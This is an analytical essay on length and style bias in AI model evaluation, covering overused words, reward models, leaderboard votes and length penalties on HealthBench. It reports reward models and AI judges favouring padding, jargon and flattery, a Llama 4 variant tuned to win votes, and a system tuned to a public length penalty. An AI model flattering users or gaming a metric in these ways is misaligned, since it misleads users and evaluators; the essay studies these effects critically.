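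Harder prompts also can't explain why developers diverged. The site picks the models for each prompt at random, so every developer's models get much the same mix of questions. Voters hadn't clearly become keener on long answers either, since LMArena found that the weight they gave to style was fairly stable over time.

### When drift points to a proxy

If the questions don't explain the drift, the models must have changed, but the change could still be an improvement. The drift looks more like the result of training on a proxy if the new style appears in tasks where nobody wants it, includes things nobody asked for, or goes further than raters would choose when comparing two answers.

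Developers may also have chosen the new style on purpose. Caoui notes that OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default and more conversational", so its tone was deliberate. But if a company makes a model warmer because warm models win votes, the votes still explain the change. Deliberate design is a separate explanation only if the company had another reason, such as evidence that people do better with warmer answers.

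### Overused words

Product teams probably don't ask for more uses of the word "nuanced". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the chat version had further training, including on preference comparisons. Both versions continued about 9,850 abstracts of medical papers from the first half of each.

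Both versions of the model were given the first half of scientific abstracts and asked to continue them, so the scientists' own second halves are a reasonable guide to how often a word belongs there. The chat version used 814 different words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of them more often than the scientists had. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the chat version's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

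To find out whether raters could have caused this, Juzek and Ward had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts. They excluded versions containing notorious words such as "delve", then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of the overused words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After excluding nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the version with more overused words 52.4 per cent of the time.

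The evidence for even this slight preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the win rate differs from zero instead of 50 per cent, which would mean no preference. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a result this far from an even split would arise by chance about one time in eight.

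Raters also seemed to dislike "nuanced", the word that had increased most. The version with more overused words won only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, but they suggest that the word may have stood out to people. In an earlier experiment of theirs, participants reacted much more negatively to "delve" than to other buzzwords, according to Florida State University's *Why Does ChatGPT ‘Delve’ So Much?*.

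If the slight preference is real, it could in principle produce a huge change in wording. If training reaches the best balance between the reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the odds of one version of an answer over another become

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / penalty weight)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4 per cent win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.096. If the two versions were equally likely at first, the preferred version becomes 2.6 times as likely as the other with a penalty weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.02, it becomes about 120 times as likely and could make up 99 per cent of answers.

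If everyone has to get the same version, it makes sense to choose the one that a small majority prefers. But a rater who sees "furthermore" in one answer can't object that the word appears in every answer, while someone who uses the assistant daily can.

### Feedback or imitation

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, repeated the comparison with six families of open models and 42,000 abstracts. They took a passage of 50 words from each text and calculated the share of passages that contained a given word. They then estimated how much of the chat models' overuse had arisen after the base stage:

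shift = the smaller of (chat − human) and (chat − base), minus any excess of base over human

Suppose a word appears in 10 per cent of the human passages, 12 per cent of the base model's and 20 per cent of the chat model's. The chat model exceeds the human figure by 10 points and the base figure by 8. The base model was already 2 points too high, so the shift is 8 − 2 = 6 points.

| Word | Chat models' excess over human text (points) | Shift after the base stage (points) |
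|---|---|---|
| furthermore | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| additionally | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| highlight | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| crucial | 5.3 | 5.2 |

Other overused words have a different origin. The share of passages containing "suggest" was 9.3 percentage points higher for chat models than for scientists, but base models already exceeded scientists by 9.6 points, so later training can't have caused the overuse.

Juzek and colleagues call their measure a preference shift, but it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the example answers that chat models also learn to imitate. If the writers of those examples liked "furthermore", imitation alone could explain the increase. Researchers could check this with OLMo, one of the six families, because its developer has published all the training data.

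Further training didn't make the models' writing less human overall. In five of the six families, the chat version's word use was closer to the scientists' than the base version's was. The pattern weakened or reversed when the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

Juzek and colleagues also question whether the overuse is a failure of training, since the models may be following the raters' tastes correctly. The problem would then be that raters and users have different tastes.

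### Changing one feature at a time

Reward models make it easier to test whether training goes further than people would choose, because researchers can give a reward model and a person the same two answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to have more of one feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it, so both versions in a pair were rewrites. Four reward models scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

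The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, but people preferred it only 33.7 per cent of the time. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent for people. They chose the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, about as often as people did. The increase in bullet points may therefore reflect what people want, at least for the one-sentence questions in this test, but the increase in length is harder to defend.

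The gap may have come from the data used to train these reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4 per cent of the time. Yet people mostly rejected jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. In ordinary comparisons, jargon probably comes with expertise, and the reward models seem to have learned to reward jargon even when the expertise is missing.

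The length test did not fully isolate length. The researchers told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else, but in the paper's own example, about exercise, the longer answer adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and an effect on a stress hormone. People may also have rejected some longer versions because the wording was clumsy, not because the extra words were useless. The researchers themselves were the human judges for vagueness, which the reward models also favoured more than people did.

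The study also tested three language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judges. They chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models favoured flattery no more than people did. A developer who trained an assistant on the verdicts of AI judges could therefore make it more flattering than people would choose. AI judges are a plausible cause of the more upbeat tone in Caoui's samples, but the data can't show which models were trained on their verdicts.

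### Preferences nobody thought to test

The researchers in that study had to decide in advance which features to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead used software to find how answers differed in seven collections of comparisons. A language model described the differences in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning when length stayed the same. They left out questions with a single correct answer, such as mathematics problems.

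In the votes from LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points. In Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about people's values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points. But an estimated 18 per cent of the raters in that collection preferred paragraphs, so a model that always used bullet points would please most of the raters but annoy this minority.

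Raters' preferences could help explain the drift towards confident answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question made raters 14 percentage points less likely to choose an answer. They may have wanted a direct answer where one was possible, but a model could learn from their choices to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it is warranted.

A reward model could also learn a preference that no rater holds. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that these answers lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, not because the raters opposed it. A reward model trained on these choices might still mark down an answer about sustainability even when the user asks about it.

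These are correlations, so the features may not have caused the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a pattern from the data whether or not the pattern is causal.

Preferences also differ between the collections. Flippant jokes helped answers win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt them in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such collections when they train a model, so the model's style may not match what any one group of raters prefers.

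### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put that version in second place, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison at first mistook the high-ranking model for the released one in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction.

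LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji (The Decoder, 2025). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that it had changed its leaderboard policies.

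| Version | Ranking | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Votes alone | 2nd |
| Experimental | Adjusted for length and formatting | 5th |
| Released | Leaderboard on 12 April | 32nd |

The Decoder doesn't specify whether the released version's rank was adjusted for style. It also notes that the score differences between models were often marginal, so a model can drop many places without being much less popular.

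The experimental version fell only three places after the adjustment, so length and formatting alone probably don't explain a gap of thirty. Tone may explain some of the rest. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and that the experimental version lost places when the site adjusted for tone and emoji as well as style. Emoji made almost no difference to the votes once the other features were held fixed, so they may just have accompanied the cheerful tone.

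Luck may also have helped. In a paper discussed by Willison, researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the release. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score among them would be about two standard errors too high by chance.

The case shows that a version tuned for votes can rank far above the version a developer releases. The two versions may have differed in content as well as style, and people may enjoy chatty answers, so the gap doesn't show that voters were fooled. The released version's 32nd place also doesn't prove that it was less useful, since the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same leaderboard.

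Researchers could separate style from content by rewriting the experimental version's answers in the released version's plainer style, keeping the same facts, and asking people to vote between the original and rewritten answers. If the originals won by a wide margin, style would explain much of the gap between the two versions.

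## What corrections for length and style assume

Anyone who corrects scores for length can correct too little, which leaves padded answers with points they didn't earn, or too much, which takes deserved points away from thorough answers. Which error is more likely depends on what they assume length represents.

### Subtracting style from the votes

In 2024 Arena added a ranking that controls for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that started the site, explains the method. It adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Miroyan and colleagues later did for Search Arena, and terms for formatting as well. In simplified form, the gap between two models becomes

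strength of A − strength of B + β × length difference + formatting terms

The formatting terms cover headings, bold type and lists. Each difference is relative to the total for both answers:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 40-token answer against a 20-token one therefore counts as a large difference (0.33), and a 520-token answer against a 500-token one as a tiny difference (0.02). The regression estimates β and the models' strengths together. If models tend to do better against the same rivals when their answers are relatively longer, β rises, and the regression attributes more of each long-winded model's success to length and the rest to the model's strength.

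Suppose Model A covers six useful points in 300 words and Model B covers two in 100. Voters care only about useful points, and A wins 69 per cent of the votes, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8. The length difference is 200/400 = 0.5. If every point in the data takes 50 words, the regression can't separate the effect of points from the effect of length. A β of 1.6 can explain all the votes, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. The two models then come out equally strong, and A gets no credit for covering more useful points.

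Real data also contain padded answers, which lower β if voters ignore the padding. Suppose β is only 0.8. Model A then keeps a lead of 0.4, equivalent to winning 60 per cent of the votes. A third model pads two points out to 300 words, and voters like it no better than B. After the correction, it is 0.4 behind B. The correction therefore subtracts 0.4 from both the thorough model and the padded one.

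LMSYS says the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Calling length a confounder means deciding that a model shouldn't get credit for the advantage that comes with it. LMSYS acknowledges in its post that length may go with real quality, as when a step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

The estimates also depend on which features are included. In the full regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249 and lists only 0.031. When length was left out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

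The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The post opens with the question of why Claude ranked so low when people's experience suggested otherwise, so the new order was closer to what many expected. This match is weak evidence for the correction, since a wrong adjustment can also produce a ranking that people find plausible.

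Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar regression for another voting site. This regression also controls for how long an answer takes to load. Voters tended to prefer slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a wait with more thorough work. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd place to 7th. But Claude models that reason first also beat the versions that don't on harder prompts. If the extra time produced better answers, the control removed credit for that improvement.

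Controlling for formatting is easier to defend in the case of OpenAI's o3, which rose from 9th to 5th on the same site when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone. The API that supplied o3's answers didn't format them consistently, so the plain text was partly an accident of how Scale AI obtained them.

### Training on rewritten answers

A regression adjusts the results after people have voted. Kim and colleagues instead change the examples a reward model learns from. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers in 50,000 pairs where the preferred answer was longer. They counted a pair as showing length bias if a reward model's choice changed when the lengths of the answers changed, and 47 per cent of the pairs met that test.

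Suppose a reward model scores the padded egg answer higher than "Cook for six minutes, or six and a half for a large egg." A program shortens the padded answer to about the same length, which leaves little more than "cook for six minutes", and the reward model now scores the other answer higher. That comparison becomes a new training example, with the answer about large eggs as the winner. Other examples pair an original answer with a version of the same length but worse content, and label the original as the winner. Together, these examples should train the reward model to score answers by their content, regardless of length.

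The method assumes that extra words add nothing if the meaning stays the same. That is true of the padded answer, but shortening the useful egg answer to ten words would remove most of its advice. Kim and colleagues exclude pairs with extreme differences in length, and their classifier is supposed to catch changes of meaning. The main risk is that the classifier misses one and the reward model learns that the thorough answer was the worse of the two. No person checks the new label, which comes from reversing a reward model's choice.

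In comparisons where people had chosen a much shorter answer, the corrected reward model agreed with them 49.3 per cent of the time, up from 24.9 per cent, but guessing would give 50 per cent. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8 to 49.1 per cent, and its results in the other three categories were also close to 50. The model may have stopped rewarding length without learning to reward much else.

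Yet an assistant trained with the corrected reward model improved. It beat an older Llama model in 32.6 per cent of comparisons, against 28.5 per cent for an assistant trained with the uncorrected reward model, although its answers were 45 per cent shorter. Correcting the win rates for length changed them to 37.2 and 19.0 per cent. The raw win rates are the better evidence, because they don't depend on a second assumption about length. The starting model already wrote long answers, so a reward that no longer favoured length may have been enough to help.

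### Letting the question decide

A single correction treats a request for a date like a request for an essay. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this throws away a legitimate preference. Their reward model has three parts, which it learns together:

reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

They expect people to want a fuller answer when asking for something to be explained as if to a five-year-old, and a direct one when asking what gives garlic its spice, so the weight should be larger for the first prompt.

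They compared this method with two blanket corrections. One balances the training data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The other, called ODIN, learns a separate score for length and then discards it.

| Reward model | Agreed with people | Wrong when people chose the shorter answer | Wrong when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
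| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Weight set by the prompt | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that the blanket corrections suppress length too much because they agree with raters less often. But agreement can't show whether the raters' votes were right, and if some raters chose padding, a correction that works should agree with them less often. The figures imply that the longer answer won about 59 per cent of the comparisons, so a program that always picked the longer answer would match people about as well as the reward model trained on balanced data.

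The paper also labels a comparison "length-sensitive" if the longer answer won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one did, whatever the question. The garlic question would count as length-sensitive if the longer answer won.

Better evidence comes from the assistants trained with each reward model. The assistant trained with the prompt-dependent reward wrote answers about 13 per cent shorter than the one trained with the uncorrected reward. GPT-4o judged its answers better 37 per cent of the time and worse 28 per cent. The assistants trained with the two blanket corrections lost to the uncorrected one more often than they beat it. GPT-4o showed little preference for length in Soumik's tests, so a bias towards long answers probably doesn't explain these results.

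The gain in agreement was less robust. With two other base models, the prompt-dependent method agreed with people slightly less often than no correction did, though more often than either blanket correction.

This method's main risk is rewarding padding, because it learns from votes which prompts deserve long answers. If length most easily impresses hurried raters on open-ended questions, the reward model will learn to favor long answers to those questions. The method also uses only the prompt to determine how long an answer should be, so it can't set different lengths for a beginner and an expert who ask the same question.

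### Putting a price on length

HealthBench is a set of tests from OpenAI that score answers about health against criteria written by experts. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts each score for length:

adjusted score = raw score − price × (characters − 2,000) / 500

Scores run from 0 to 100. The length penalty is 2.99 points on the main test, 3.92 on a harder version called HealthBench Hard, 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' tasks, and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. To set these penalties, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how scores changed with length. The table shows results on the main test, and its last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

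| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 2,208 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1,724 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.1 Instant's lead of 2.9 points over GPT-5.3 Instant disappears.

Varying one model's verbosity is a better way to estimate how length affects scores than comparing different models, because the model's knowledge stays the same. But a more verbose answer may also contain more useful advice, as GPT-4's detailed answers did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The length penalty deducts the average gain from extra text, whatever the source of that gain. On HealthBench Professional, another 500 characters raise the adjusted score only if they add more than 1.47 points. The penalty rightly lowers the score for filler that meets no criterion,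 but it also lowers the score for a useful warning that the experts didn't think to include in the criteria, so this correction, too, can punish thoroughness.

OpenAI adjusts scores for length because long answers can raise scores artificially and because unnecessary length makes answers less useful to readers. The size of the adjustment fits only the first reason. It deducts about twenty times as much for the same 500 characters on HealthBench Hard as on HealthBench Consensus, though they surely don't take a doctor twenty times as long to read. Models already score about 95 on the Consensus test, so extra text can't raise their scores much there.

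The formula also adds points to answers under 2,000 characters. It would give a blank answer 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.3 Instant's adjusted score is 20.2, so a straight-line correction clearly doesn't suit very short answers.

Other developers now report scores adjusted in the same way, and the deductions can be large. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 73.4 on HealthBench Professional before the adjustment and 59.8 after. At OpenAI's rate of deduction for length, that 13.6-point difference implies an average answer of about 6,600 characters.

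Adjusting for length can reverse a ranking. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the medical model KMed-31B an adjusted score of 25.3 on HealthBench Hard, far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Undoing the adjustment gives raw scores of roughly 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. KMed-31B could be slightly better or much worse, depending on whether the extra 2,400 characters helped readers, which neither score measures.

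*InclusionMed* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional results for two of the strongest current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without adjustment for length, Claude met 84.2 per cent of the criteria for completeness, weighted by importance, and GPT-6 Astra met 73.9 per cent. Claude also led on accuracy, by 77.4 to 75.6 per cent. On length-adjusted scores, GPT-6 Astra led in nine of fourteen areas of medicine. Length may not fully explain that lead, because GPT-6 Astra also did better on some criteria, such as gathering information and communicating well. But a clinician who wanted the most complete answer could reasonably prefer Claude despite its lower adjusted score.

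Once a length penalty is public, developers can adjust their systems to it. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system made of several AI agents. Before the penalty, its answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68 points on HealthBench Professional, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 71. At the midpoints of these ranges, the penalty is 1.5 and 7.4 points, which puts the shorter answers ahead. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789. Answers under 2,000 characters had done worst, averaging 47, because they left out required content. With a larger penalty, even those could have scored higher than the longer answers.

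*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets its own length penalty, equivalent to about 2.9 points per 500 characters, and measures length from the median answer instead of from 2,000 characters. It also gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, and the length adjustment can't change that score. This safeguard is sensible because brevity shouldn't make up for dangerous advice.

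### Whether style should count

All these corrections try to separate an answer's style from its substance. Nathan Lambert, who has helped train open models such as Tülu 3, doubts that the two can be separated so easily. In the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that "Style is intertwined with what the information is" and points out that retelling a known story can produce a new bestseller. If training only makes a model more fun to use, Lambert still considers that a real benefit.

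On this view, a ranking that corrects for style doesn't reflect the answers users receive, which include headings and vary in length. A user may understand one explanation but not another that states the same facts.

Lambert's own example shows how hard it is to separate style from content. The book prints two versions of Tülu 3's answer to a question about human feedback, one from before preference training and one from after. Lambert describes the information as similar and the second answer as longer and more structured. But only the second answer mentions the risk of misuse. A correction for length and lists would also remove some of the credit the answer gets for that addition.

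Lambert's book describes length bias as a common symptom of badly done preference training, and credits length corrections with letting "shorter, useful models" win. Lambert also attributes the popularity of Meta's Llama 3 partly to its being more succinct than its rivals, so valuing style doesn't have to mean valuing length.

One reply is that users can set the length themselves. OpenAI's models have verbosity settings, and a written instruction alone shortened the diagnostic system's answers by more than a third. If users can choose the length, it makes sense to compare models at the same length and to give a model little credit for writing long answers by default.

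This reply is good for length but weaker for the rest of style. A setting can halve the number of words without making an explanation clearer. Users also can't see what a shorter answer has left out, such as the critical points missing in Cahyono's tests. If users can easily ask for less, they need less protection from models that write too much, which weakens the case for a heavy penalty.

Evaluators could test every model at several lengths, such as 500, 2,000 and 4,000 characters. OpenAI already varies verbosity to measure the effect of length on scores, but it combines the results into a single adjustment for all models. Separate scores for each length would let a clinician in a hurry and a patient with time to read each use the scores that fit their needs. They would also help distinguish padding from thoroughness, because shortening answers from 4,000 characters to 500 should lower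 the score of a thorough model a lot but the score of a model that pads only a little.
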